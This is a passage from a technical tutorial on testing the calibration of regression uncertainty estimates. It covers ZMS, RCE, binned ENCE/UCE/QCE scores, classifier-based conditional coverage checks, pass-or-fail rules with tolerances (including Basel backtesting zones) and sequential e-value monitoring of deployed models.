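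The older SKCE test is therefore the better of the two for an ordinary Gaussian regressor, and 400 outcomes can be enough to detect a local fault that pooled tests average away. Both tests require the user to choose how similar two forecasts must be to count as neighbours, and if that choice is too broad, opposite faults can cancel out as they do in pooled tests. A rejection also doesn't show whether σ is too small, too large, or wrong only for some predictions, because the kernel statistic is a single number with no unit.

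## Checking small and large predicted uncertainties separately

A model can pass a check that averages over all its predictions and still misstate the uncertainty of every one. Suppose it predicts σ = 1 for 200 outcomes and σ = 2 for another 200. Its errors are unbiased and Gaussian, but their true standard deviations are 1.3 in the first group and 1.114 in the second. The true standard deviation is then 30% larger than predicted where σ is small and 44% smaller where σ is large.

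The squared z-scores average 1.69 in the first half and 0.31 in the second, so the overall ZMS is 1, its target value. The 95% intervals contain 86.8% of outcomes in the first half and practically all in the second. Overall coverage is 93.4%, and the binomial test would reject this model only about one time in four. But ZMS computed separately on either half would be nearly seven standard errors from 1.

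RCE does detect a problem. Its value is about 0.23, more than five standard errors from 0, because it weights predictions by σ², so the underconfident ones with σ = 2 dominate the result. But RCE does not show that the other half is overconfident. An analyst who then shrank every σ by 23% would leave the errors in that half 1.7 times as large as stated.

If a model uses only two values of σ, ZMS and RCE can't both equal their ideal values unless both values of σ are right. With three or more, they can equal their ideal values even when σ is wrong. Suppose a model states σ = 1, 2 and 3 for a third of cases each, and the errors are respectively 1.18, 0.60 and 1.11 times as large as stated. ZMS is then 1 and RCE is 0, although the third of predictions with σ = 2 are badly underconfident.

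### Sorting the predictions into bins

Levi and colleagues proposed a simple way to find such faults, which many papers now use:

1. Sort the test cases by σ.
2. Cut the sorted list into bins with equal numbers of cases.
3. In each bin, compute the root mean variance (RMV) and the root mean squared error (RMSE).
4. Plot RMSE against RMV, with one point for each bin.

For a calibrated model, the points lie near the diagonal. Points above it indicate overconfidence, and points below it indicate underconfidence. The model with two values of σ gives points at (1, 1.3) and (2, 1.11). The plot slopes slightly downwards because the model's errors are smaller where its σ is larger.

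In the running example, ten bins hold 40 outcomes each, and the points scatter around a line 20% above the diagonal. With 40 Gaussian errors, chance alone changes the RMSE by about 11%, so usually about one of the ten points will land below the diagonal. A single bin of this size is weak evidence, but nine out of ten points on the same side of the diagonal are much stronger evidence.

A plot of ZMS for each bin also works, because σ hardly varies within a narrow bin and so the two statistics cannot differ much. The last bin is often an exception, because it contains the largest σ values and can span a wide range.

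### ENCE, UCE and QCE

Three scores condense the binned comparison into a single number. For B bins and N outcomes, with N_j outcomes in bin j,

ENCE = (1/B) Σ |RMV_j − RMSE_j| / RMV_j

UCE = Σ (N_j/N) |MSE_j − MV_j|

QCE(p) = Σ (N_j/N) |c_j − p|

Here MSE_j and MV_j are the mean squared error and mean variance in bin j, and c_j is the coverage of the intervals with nominal level p in that bin. Levi and colleagues introduced ENCE, the expected normalized calibration error. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) computes UCE, the uncertainty calibration error, with bins of equal width instead of equal count. Küppers and colleagues introduced QCE, the quantile calibration error, for predictions with one or several outcomes. With several outcomes, c_j is the share of cases whose squared Mahalanobis distance is below the chi-square limit for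 level p.

| Score | Unit | Value for the model with two values of σ |
|---|---|---|
| ENCE | none | 0.37 |
| UCE | squared unit of the outcome | 1.72 |
| QCE at 95% | none (a share of outcomes) | 0.066 |

UCE depends on the units of the outcomes, which matters when comparing results. If the outcomes are lengths, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies UCE by 10,000 and leaves ENCE unchanged. UCE also depends mostly on the bins with the largest σ, which contribute 80% of its value in the table. According to *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023), an advantage of ENCE is that it expresses the gap relative to the predicted uncertainty.

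ENCE gives more weight to overconfidence than to underconfidence. A bin contributes 1 if its errors are twice as large as stated, but only 0.5 if they are half as large as stated, and an underconfident bin cannot contribute more than 1. Pernot uses a variant, ZMSE, which averages the absolute logarithm of each bin's ZMS, so that a ZMS of 2 counts as much as a ZMS of 0.5.

Unlike ENCE, QCE depends on the shape of the errors as well as their size. Küppers and colleagues averaged QCE over 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95, using 20 bins, for the object detector RetinaNet on the COCO image dataset. Multiplying every variance by one fitted constant reduced ENCE from 0.530 to 0.072 but raised QCE from 0.115 to 0.167. The errors have heavy tails, so when σ matches the squared errors, the intervals at most levels contain too many outcomes.

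### Random uncertainties that pass a coverage check

Besides the theoretical counterexample in the first section, Levi and colleagues tested the coverage-based definition of Kuleshov and colleagues on a trained network. They generated 50,000 cases with an input x between 0.1 and 1 and an outcome drawn from N(x, x²), so the true standard deviation was x. The network learned to predict the mean, but its σ was a random number between 1 and 10, independent of x.

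Levi and colleagues then recalibrated these predictions on 6,000 separate cases with the method of Kuleshov and colleagues. The coverage curve followed the diagonal almost perfectly, but the binned plot showed that σ did not track the size of the errors. Because σ was random, the errors were about equally large in every bin. Levi and colleagues' own recalibration method, which multiplies every σ by one constant, could not fix this either, and ENCE stayed high.

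On real predictions the difference between the two recalibration methods was much smaller. Levi and colleagues trained an object detector on COCO and tested the predicted uncertainty of its boxes on about 37,000 objects in road scenes. Before recalibration, ENCE was between 12.6% and 25.4% for the four numbers that describe a box. Their scaling factor, between 1.1 and 1.2, reduced it to between 4.7% and 8.4%. The method of Kuleshov and colleagues gave lower ENCE than scaling did for the box's position (3.9% and 6.0%) and higher ENCE for its width and height (12.6% and 11.2%). The recalibration method based on the coverage curve can therefore work well when σ is already informative, even though the curve is a poor check of whether σ is informative.

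The uninformative constant model from the first section also passes the check when predictions are binned by σ, as Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues point out in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021). ENCE therefore doesn't capture sharpness, although *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025), whose benchmark favours the score, suggests that it does.

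That is why Levi and colleagues report the coefficient of variation of σ alongside ENCE. It is 0.33 for the model with two values of σ. They regard a high value as desirable, but it is desirable only if σ varies with the errors. Their random σ has a coefficient of variation of about 0.47 before recalibration, higher than all four values for the real detector, which range from 0.26 to 0.40.

### Why ENCE has no fixed passing value

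A perfectly calibrated model does not score zero. In a bin with n Gaussian errors, the ratio of RMSE to RMV varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(2n). ENCE takes absolute values, so chance deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. The average absolute size of Gaussian noise is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives a calibrated model an ENCE of about

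1/√(πn).

Since n is the number of outcomes divided by the number of bins, the score grows with the square root of the number of bins. The table gives expected values for 400 outcomes.

| Bins | Outcomes per bin | Calibrated model | Running example | Model with two values of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
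| 40 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

An ENCE of 0.13 is therefore normal for a calibrated model with 20 bins. With ten bins it would be suspicious, because a calibrated model's score then averages 0.09 and varies by chance by only about 0.02. The number of bins hardly matters when the miscalibration is large. UCE and QCE depend on the number of bins in the same way. With 20 outcomes per bin, a calibrated model has an average QCE of 0.036 at the 95% level.

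*Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023) shows that ENCE rises with the number of bins even for a calibrated model, reaching 5% with 36 bins in simulations of 5,000 outcomes. Published studies use anywhere from 10 bins to far more, so their ENCE values are seldom comparable. Pernot proposes computing ENCE for several bin counts, plotting it against the square root of the count, then fitting a straight line and extending it to zero bins. The noise should vanish there, so the line for a calibrated model should pass through zero.

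Busk and colleagues reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins for 13,885 molecular energies. For the same data, the line meets the axis at 1.9%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Some of the original 5% came from a few very large errors that fell into the same bin. The 1.9% is statistically significant but small.

The extrapolation is better for testing whether a model is calibrated than for measuring how miscalibrated it is. As the bins get smaller, noise outweighs the miscalibration, and the curve bends towards the one for a calibrated model. A straight line through the running example's values for 10, 20 and 40 bins meets the axis at about 0.15, although the errors are 20% larger than stated. The method also needs more data than many test sets contain. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) advises at least 30 outcomes per bin and finds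 that values for fewer than about 16 to 36 bins may not follow the line. A test set of 400 outcomes can't meet both conditions, because 30 outcomes per bin allows at most 13 bins.

Tied values of σ also make the score depend on the order of the cases in the file. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method that fits a step function, leaves the 13,885 molecular energies with only 138 distinct values of σ, so equal-count bins split groups of identical σ arbitrarily. Shuffling the file and recalculating the score shows how much the order affects it.

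### Simulated reference values

Simulation can provide the missing reference value for ENCE. The analyst keeps the model's σ values, draws artificial errors σᵢεᵢ that are calibrated by construction, computes ENCE with the same bins, and repeats this thousands of times. The average ENCE is the expected score for a calibrated model with those σ values.

The difficulty is choosing a distribution for ε. Pernot simulated calibrated data sets of 2,000 to 16,000 outcomes and found that the spread of σ had little effect on the average ENCE. With Gaussian ε, the average was 0.56√(B/N), which agrees with the formula above because 1/√π is 0.564. With a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, it was 0.004 + 0.779√(B/N). For 400 outcomes in ten bins, the reference value is therefore 0.09 with the Gaussian and 0.13 with the Student's t.

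The error distribution assumed for the simulated reference can change whether a model passes. One of the nine data sets from the section on error sizes, a linear regression for diffusion data, has an ENCE of 0.097 in 20 bins, with a bootstrap interval from 0.074 to 0.101. That interval contains the Student's t reference of 0.083 but not the Gaussian reference of 0.058, so the model passes only with the Student's t reference. Its z-scores are nearly Gaussian, which favours rejection. The other eight sets fail with either reference. Pernot concludes that simulated references for ENCE are unreliable when the shape of the errors is unknown.

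Pernot finds that taking the shape from the observed z-scores often reproduces the errors better than assuming a Gaussian. But miscalibration can itself give the z-scores heavy tails. In the model with two values of σ, the errors are Gaussian in each half, but the pooled z-scores have a kurtosis of 4.4 instead of 3 because they mix a wide distribution with a narrow one. Simulating errors with these tails raises the reference value and hides part of the miscalibration. It is safer to look at the shape of the z-scores within each bin, if the bins are large enough.

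### Grouping by inputs instead of by σ

All of these scores group cases by predicted uncertainty, so they can't separate cases with the same predicted σ. Suppose an electricity-demand model predicts σ = 2 for every day, but its errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 on mild days and 2.4 on hot days, which are equally common. The mean squared error is about 4, which matches the predicted variance, and sorting by σ can't reveal that the model is overconfident on hot days. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* describes the general case: a calibrated model can be wrong about inputs that it fails to distinguish, as long as the errors cancel within each set of such inputs.

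Levi and colleagues wrote that their definition of calibration captures whether a model correctly predicts the expected error for each example. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, disputes this and distinguishes "consistency", which is calibration across values of σ, from "adaptivity", which is calibration across values of the inputs. Model builders mostly test consistency, although people who use a model for a particular molecule or patient mostly need adaptivity.

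Pernot tested both on the molecular energies from Busk and colleagues, whose overall ZMS is close to 1. The test sorts the cases by a chosen variable, splits them into 100 bins of about 139 cases each, and counts the bins whose 95% bootstrap interval for ZMS contains 1. For a calibrated model, the count should be about 95.

| Variable used for sorting | Share of bins that pass |
|---|---|
| Stated σ | 86% |
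| Molecular mass | 60% |
| Fraction of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen | 62% |

The first result, 86%, is barely worse than chance would produce, because Pernot's earlier simulations showed that bootstrap intervals from samples of about 100 can have a true coverage of only 90%. The other two results are clear failures. For molecules lighter than about 120 daltons, ZMS is around 0.5 in many bins, so the stated σ is about 1.4 times too large. Someone screening light molecules would discard good predictions as too uncertain, and the plot of RMSE against RMV would not show the problem.

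The best variables to group the data by are those that matter to the user, such as the patient's age or the type of road. Known groups need no binning. When the input is an image or a molecular graph, a summary such as mass can be used instead. The predicted value μ is always available, but Pernot warns that it may correlate strongly with the error and create misleading patterns. Bins based on inputs can also contain very different σ values, which makes RCE sensitive to a few large ones again, so ZMS is the better statistic for these bins.

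Searching random subsets for the worst-calibrated one avoids having to choose a variable to group by, but a random subset is unlikely to match the region where the uncertainties are miscalibrated. If the search does find a problem, it doesn't explain it. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* checked blood-pressure models by σ and by other variables, and found behaviour that the overall scores did not show. It stresses such checks because a clinician often has only one or a few measurements per patient.

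### Training a classifier to predict the misses

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, use a classifier to find groups of inputs where prediction intervals have the wrong coverage. They label each held-out outcome a hit if it lies in its interval and a miss otherwise, then train the classifier to predict the label from the inputs. If 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes at every input, no classifier can do better in the long run than one that always predicts a 90% chance of a hit. If a classifier does better, it has found inputs where the coverage differs from 90%.

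They call the improvement the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT). In the version they recommend, each outcome contributes

sign(h − p) × (Z − p),

where p is the nominal level, h is the classifier's predicted probability of a hit, and Z is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. At the 90% level, a miss where the classifier expected too little coverage adds 0.9, and a hit there subtracts 0.1. Where it expected too much coverage, the signs are reversed. The average over all outcomes estimates the mean absolute gap between the true coverage at each input and 90%.

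Braun and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation, so they never evaluate a classifier on outcomes it trained on. This avoids the problem that ENCE and QCE have with chance deviations. A classifier can fit noise in its training folds, but that noise doesn't recur in the evaluation fold, so ERT averages zero for intervals with the right coverage everywhere. For faulty intervals, its long-run value is at most the true gap, because an imperfect classifier misses some of it.

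With correct 90% intervals and 400 outcomes, a single estimate still has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so an average coverage gap of 2 points would go unnoticed. At the 95% level, a classifier that takes σ as an input and learns the difference between the two halves of the opening example would score about 0.066, which equals the QCE given above and is about six standard errors from zero.

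Braun and colleagues compared ERT with older methods on simulated data with eight inputs, only the first of which affects the spread of the outcomes. One set of 90% intervals had the same width everywhere, and the other had the correct width for each input. The table gives results for 1,500 test outcomes.

| Method | Constant width | Correct width |
|---|---|---|
| ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Average coverage gap over clusters of similar inputs | 0.016 | 0.014 |
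| Lowest coverage in any slice of the input space | 0.740 | 0.790 |

The true average gap for the constant intervals is 0.098. The clusters hardly distinguish the two cases because seven of the eight inputs that define them are irrelevant. The worst-slice search finds a fault in both cases because some of the many slices will have low coverage by chance, and it was still unreliable with 50,000 outcomes. The comparison would look different if the analyst had known to group by the first input, so ERT is most useful when nobody knows which input matters.

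The check's sensitivity depends on the classifier. Braun and colleagues compared classifiers on the eight largest regression data sets in a public benchmark, using intervals that ignored differences in error size. They measured the gap each classifier detected as a percentage of the largest gap any of them detected. LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, averaged 69%, and grouping by clusters averaged 34%. The best classifier, a neural network pretrained on tables, reached 73% but needs a graphics processor to run quickly. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM as the default.

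ERT can be split into a part from inputs with too much coverage and a part from inputs with too little, which helps find a remedy. But it tests only one nominal level at a time, and a score near zero may mean that the classifier was too weak or the test set too small to detect these errors.

### Why no test set can certify every input

Any classifier has to generalise from some inputs to others. The limit that Zhao and colleagues proved for whole predictive distributions, described in the first section, also applies to σ alone. Suppose a model predicts σ = 1 everywhere, but the true standard deviation of its errors alternates between 1.3 and 0.557 in strips of the input too narrow for two test cases to share one. The data then look as if the standard deviation of each error were picked at random from those two values. If it were, the predicted variance would be right at every input, because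 1.3² and 0.557² average 1.

Later theorems extend this to tests of calibration. *T-Cal* (2022) proves for classifiers that if miscalibration can oscillate arbitrarily fast, any test with a 5% false-alarm rate can miss it at least 95% of the time, however large the sample, which is no better than rejecting 5% of models at random. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) shows that no estimator of the expected calibration error, the counterpart of ENCE for classifiers, is reliable for every model and every distribution. The exception is for procedures whose output takes a limited set of constant values. Similarly, in regression, two groups are enough to test the variance calibration of a model that predicts only two values of σ, although this does not test calibration by input.

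The same obstacle applies to prediction intervals. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), if a method guarantees 95% coverage at every input for every distribution, and no single input value has positive probability, its interval must include any given outcome, however implausible, at least 95% of the time. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives limits of this kind by treating coverage at one input as average coverage over a larger family of distributions.

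These results rule out only guarantees that make no assumptions. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) argues that requiring such guarantees is too strict in practice. Under mild assumptions, its methods approach calibration at individual inputs at the best possible rate as the data grow. If error sizes change only gradually between similar inputs, the errors of neighbouring cases give information about each other that bins and classifiers can use. But the test set can't fully confirm that error sizes change this gradually.

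Even with that assumption, the test is less sensitive when the groups are smaller. Splitting 400 outcomes into ten groups raises the smallest understatement of uncertainty that the ZMS test can reliably detect from 10% for the whole set to 35% for each group, before any correction for testing several groups. With a test set of this size, testing two to four groups chosen in advance for their importance to the user is usually more informative than testing twenty bins.

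## Setting a pass-or-fail rule

Each test so far produces a number, and someone then has to decide whether to use the model. A decision rule specifies in advance which statistic to use, which direction counts against the model, how much miscalibration is tolerable, how often a correct model may fail, and how many outcomes to collect. Bank supervisors apply such a rule to 99% value-at-risk forecasts, using 250 days of outcomes. Under the Basel framework, published by the Bank for International Settlements, up to four exceptions (losses above the stated value at risk) put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. A multiplier that helps set the bank's required capital rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red.

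According to the BIS, an accurate model has exactly five exceptions in 6.7% of samples and five or more in 10.8%. It reaches ten about once in 4,000 samples. But a model as overconfident as the running example, with losses 1.2 times as spread out as stated, still falls in the green zone about one time in five. With 250 days, no single cut-off would make it rare both to fail an accurate model and to pass an inaccurate one, which is why there is an amber zone. SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, the Saudi central bank's version of the text, explains that both accurate and inaccurate models can produce amber results, and encourages banks to present more information about their models before SAMA acts.

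*Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026) recommends declaring three numbers before seeing any data: the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, the smallest discrepancy worth detecting, and the lowest acceptable chance of detecting it. For 400 outcomes, a simple rule is to reject the model if 28 or more fall outside their 95% intervals. A correct model then fails 4.8% of the time, and the rule has an 80% chance of detecting Gaussian errors that are 12% larger than stated. Detecting errors that are only 5% larger than stated with the same reliability requires about 2,200 outcomes. Computing the chance of detection afterwards from the observed discrepancy doesn't help, because it mostly restates the test result.

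### Rejecting only overconfidence

This rule is one-sided because it has no upper limit on coverage. The two-sided test in the section on coverage also rejects a model with 11 or fewer misses, so it must allow up to 29 misses instead of 27 to keep its total error rate below 5%. Dropping the upper limit raises the chance of detecting the running example from 97% to 99%.

Valentin recommends one-sided rules for safety-critical systems. A robot that underestimates the uncertainty in its position may drive off a cliff, whereas overestimating it makes the robot keep farther from the edge than it needs to. This argument works when σ sets a safety margin, but in some other uses underconfidence is the dangerous fault. For example, if a hospital monitor raises an alarm when a reading falls outside the 95% interval predicted for a healthy patient, it will miss sick patients when σ is too large.

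A two-sided rule is right when overstating and understating uncertainty both do harm. A Kalman filter, for example, gives a good position estimate too little weight if the estimate's stated variance is too large. A two-sided rule is also the natural choice for checking a published claim that σ is correct, however σ will be used.

A model can pass a one-sided test for low coverage by predicting very large uncertainties, so the rule also needs a limit on the average interval width. The analyst has to choose the direction of the test before seeing the result, because testing whichever side the result fell on doubles the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%.

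Tests of the whole distribution can be one-sided too. Valentin's version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test measures only how far the coverage curve drops below the diagonal. With 400 outcomes, this lowers the critical value from 0.068 to 0.061.

### Why large test sets reject harmless errors

Suppose the errors are Gaussian and larger than stated by a small fraction ε. ZMS is then about 1 + 2ε. Its standard error is √(2/n), so it lies about

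2ε / √(2/n) = ε√(2n)

standard errors above 1. However small ε is, this grows without limit as n increases, and the test eventually rejects the model.

If the true σ is 3% larger than predicted, a prediction of 20 ± 3 should have been 20 ± 3.09, and the 95% intervals cover 94.3% of outcomes. Few users would care about an error this small. To detect it with 80% power, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 3,500 outcomes if it uses ZMS, or just over 6,000 if it counts the outcomes inside the 95% intervals. Two-sided tests need about 4,400 and 7,800. With three million outcomes, even an error of 0.1% would usually lead to rejection. No real model has exactly the right σ, so a rejection from a very large test set is of little use until someone checks the size of the discrepancy.

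The number of held-out outcomes needed to detect a fault depends on the fault. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) simulated three models whose predicted means were wrong by different amounts. Its likelihood-ratio test reliably detected the largest fault with more than 10,000 outcomes, but detected the smallest only about 60% of the time with 50,000.

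### Tolerances, and what a pass then means

Valentin's solution is to state a tolerance ε_tol, typically between 0.01 and 0.05, and to test against shifted binomial distributions. For nominal level λ, N outcomes and error rate α, the rule rejects a model if its number of hits is

- below the α/2 quantile of Binomial(N, λ − ε_tol), or
- above the 1 − α/2 quantile of Binomial(N, λ + ε_tol).

The one-sided form keeps only the first condition and uses α instead of α/2. At the 95% level with a tolerance of two percentage points, the lowest acceptable coverage is 93%. With 400 outcomes, the one-sided rule rejects a model that has 38 or more misses.

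A model with 37 misses passes, although its measured coverage is only 90.8%. The pass means only that the data are not strong evidence of coverage below 93%. It is not evidence that coverage is above 93%. Valentin describes the tolerance version of the KS test as accepting "any model whose true coverage is at most" ε_tol short of nominal. The test does accept nearly all such models, but it also accepts many that fall further short.

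To support the stronger statement, the analyst has to test the hypothesis that coverage is 93% or lower and reject it. If coverage were 93%, the probability of no misses in n outcomes would be 0.93ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 42. Showing with 95% confidence that coverage is above 93% therefore requires at least 42 outcomes with no misses, or 66 with one. Even a model whose true coverage is 95% would have no misses in 42 outcomes only 12% of the time.

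The table compares four rules for 400 outcomes at the 95% level. The last three columns give the chance that a model passes.

| Rule | Misses allowed | True coverage 95% | True coverage 93% | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail on evidence of coverage below 95% | 27 | 95% | 47% | 1% |
| Fail on evidence of coverage below 93% | 37 | over 99.9% | 96% | 29% |
| Fail if measured coverage is below 93% | 28 | 97% | 55% | 2% |
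| Pass only on evidence of coverage above 93% | 19 | 47% | 4% | under 0.1% |

Valentin's rule, the second, almost never rejects a good model, but it passes the running example more than a quarter of the time. The fourth rule is meant to protect the user instead. It rejects a correct model more than half the time because 400 outcomes are too few to show that the model is good enough. With about 900, a correct model would pass 80% of the time. With 400 outcomes, a result between 20 and 37 misses supports neither accepting nor rejecting the model, like an amber result in the banking rule.

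The third rule compares measured coverage with the limit. Valentin gives it as the one-sided form of the tolerance rule, but it makes no allowance for chance, so it rejects a model with a true coverage of exactly 93% nearly half the time. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (Cham, Tama and Wang, 2026) uses a rule of this kind for equations that language models propose to fit data. The target is 90% coverage, and it counts as met if at least 88% of 500 test outcomes fall inside the intervals. An equation with a true coverage of 87% would meet the target 28% of the time. That is tolerable when comparing methods over 109 problems, where one change to the intervals raised the number of problems that met the target from 58 to 100. The rule would be too loose for deciding whether to accept a single equation.

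Equivalence testing requires evidence that a discrepancy is acceptably small. In *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022) apply it to human experts, who state intervals for quantities whose true values the assessor already knows. They argue that the usual direct comparison of stated and actual coverage has statistical drawbacks. A two-sided equivalence test needs a lot of data. If the test must show that coverage lies between 93% and 97%, with each side tested at the 5% level, a model evaluated on 400 outcomes passes only with exactly 19 misses. A model whose true coverage is 95% has a 9% chance of passing, and raising that chance to 80% takes a little over 1,000 outcomes.

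If the errors are Gaussian, ZMS makes better use of the same data than the count does. Coverage of 93% then corresponds to errors 8% larger than stated. With 400 outcomes, a test based on ZMS has a 71% chance of ruling out errors that large when the model is correct, compared with 47% for a test based on the count.

A tolerance fixed in percentage points is also stricter at some levels than at others. At the 99% level, a tolerance of two points allows misses to rise from 1% to 3%, which corresponds to errors 19% larger than stated. LeDuc (2026), in *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets*, instead uses a tolerance of 0.1√(λ(1 − λ)), where λ is the level. This gives five points at the 50% level, about two at 95% and one at 99%.

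LeDuc tests this tolerance with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit unacceptable and acceptable coverages. A value above 10 counts as strong evidence against the model, and a value below 1 is evidence in its favour. LeDuc's example is a Kalman filter that tracks a weight on a nonlinear spring but assumes the spring is linear. Without a tolerance, the method detected a moderate nonlinearity in 9% of trials with 20 outcomes, 64% with 200 and 98% with 2,000. It raised one false alarm in 1,000 trials with 20 outcomes and none with 200 or 2,000. With the tolerance, it accepted a mild nonlinearity at all three sample sizes. The result depends on the prior distribution for the coverages, especially when there are few outcomes, so LeDuc advises reporting the prior.

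Someone who builds conformal prediction intervals can require the stronger kind of evidence when choosing their width. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues choose the width so that one particular predictor reaches a minimum coverage with a stated confidence. For example, if the half-width is the largest of the 42 absolute errors in the calibration set, the true coverage is at least 93% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as above. Intervals chosen this way are often wider than necessary.

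### One year of weather forecasts, ten verdicts

Valentin's weather experiment shows how much the choice of rule matters. The model forecasts the next day's highest temperature at one station for 365 days in 2016. The forecast mean comes from a linear regression on the previous 30 days, and the forecast variance σ² is the variance of the regression's residuals over those days. The average σ is 3.2 °C. Valentin applied three tests at the 5% level, each with and without a tolerance of two percentage points. The coverage test counts hits at 18 levels and applies a Bonferroni correction.

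| Test | One-sided, no tolerance | One-sided, 2% | Two-sided, no tolerance | Two-sided, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 18 levels | reject | pass | reject | pass |
| KS test of folded PIT values | pass | pass | not tested | not tested |
| KS test of raw PIT values | reject | reject | reject | reject |

Of the ten verdicts on the same forecasts, six are rejections and four are passes. Anyone who chose the test after seeing the verdicts could therefore report either result.

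A test of the raw PIT values rejects the model with a p-value of 0.001, and their curve lies on one side of the diagonal. Skewed errors, which separate the median from the mean, are a more likely explanation than a small bias in the predicted means, which is Valentin's explanation. A constant bias would have to be about a quarter of σ, or 0.8 °C, to put the curve that far from the diagonal, but Valentin reports that the average forecast matches the average temperature to a tenth of a degree. If the errors are skewed, the Gaussian shape is wrong, and correcting the mean would not fix it.

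The counts show slight overconfidence at several high levels, so Valentin is too generous in concluding from the folded test that the intervals are wide enough. That test passes even without a tolerance, but the KS test is weak at those levels. With the tolerance, the counts pass too, so the data don't show a shortfall of more than two points at any level. The people who use the forecasts have to decide whether two points are acceptable.

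Valentin also split the forecasts into three groups by σ, and all three passed the two-sided test with the tolerance. With about 122 outcomes in each group, only a large fault would have caused a rejection.

### Monitoring a model in use

New outcomes keep arriving while a model is in use, and its calibration can change. Repeating an ordinary test as outcomes arrive raises the chance of a false alarm. A two-sided 5% test applied after every 40 outcomes, up to 400, rejects a correct model about 19% of the time. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that with an unlimited stream of outcomes, a false alarm is eventually certain.

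Testing only at the end of a fixed period can miss errors that cancel out over that period. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year. If the forecasts are too high for six months and too low for the next six, the PIT values for the full year can look uniform.

Arnold and colleagues and Valentin use e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the model is calibrated. For coverage, Valentin uses the likelihood ratio

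E = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where p₀ is the nominal level, p₁ is a lower coverage that the monitor should detect, and k is the number of hits among N outcomes. Take p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8. The evidence starts at 1. Each hit multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and each miss multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. A miss, a hit and another miss therefore take it to 2, 1.78 and 3.56.

For a calibrated model, the expected factor is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. The evidence then behaves like the capital of someone betting at fair odds, who can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The monitor can therefore check after every outcome and raise an alarm at 20, while keeping the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

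If the true coverage is 80%, the alarm comes after about 70 outcomes on average, about as many as a one-sided fixed test needs for 80% power. In the running example, where 90% intervals cover 83%, it takes about 150. If the true coverage is above 85.5%, the evidence shrinks on average and the monitor usually raises no alarm. A user who wants to detect smaller shortfalls has to set p₁ closer to 0.9.

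Arnold and colleagues learn p₁ from the data instead of choosing it. After each outcome, they fit a beta density, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to all the PIT values so far. The height of the fitted curve at the next PIT value is the next e-value. A curve fitted only to earlier outcomes averages 1 over uniform PIT values, so the guarantee holds. Beta densities include slopes, humps and U shapes, which cover the usual signs of bias and of a wrong σ.

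The monitor takes longer to detect a problem after a long period of good calibration. While the model is calibrated, the evidence in the 90% example typically shrinks by almost 4% per outcome and is below 0.001 after 200 outcomes. If coverage then drops to 80%, the monitor needs about 230 more outcomes to detect it, instead of the 70 it would need without the earlier record. Farran's PITMonitor is designed to detect such changes and estimate when they happened. On a standard benchmark, it detected changes about as often as the strongest competing methods, but took much longer when the change affected only part of the input space.

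On Valentin's weather forecasts, the evidence at the 90% level crossed 20 around day 100 to 150, after a streak of misses, and later fell back. An alarm at the first crossing is valid even if the evidence later shrinks. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* found similar episodes in inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Bayesian vector autoregressions were overconfident mainly during upheavals such as the financial crisis and the inflation that followed the pandemic. Tests on the full sample often missed these failures.

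Valentin's second experiment monitors a simulated robot that estimates its position from noisy measurements of its distance to beacons. The software represents the position as a cloud of 500 weighted points, but doesn't account for the robot's steady drift in one direction. At each step, the monitor picks a random direction, projects the cloud and the true position onto it, and checks whether the true position lies in the cloud's central 90% interval. Valentin ran the simulation 20 times for each amount of drift.

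| Drift | Runs with an alarm within 500 steps | Median step of the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | none |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | about 330 |
| Twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | about 143 |

Alarms become more frequent and come sooner as the drift grows, as they should, but the monitor missed the largest drift in 11 of 20 runs. One reason is that most random directions are not close to the direction of the drift, which weakens the evidence. At half the drift, the software is still wrong, but the monitor raised no alarms. Valentin takes this as a sign that false alarms are under control, but it could equally mean that the monitor is insensitive. Twenty runs without an alarm are also compatible with an alarm rate of up to 14%.

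### When outcomes depend on each other

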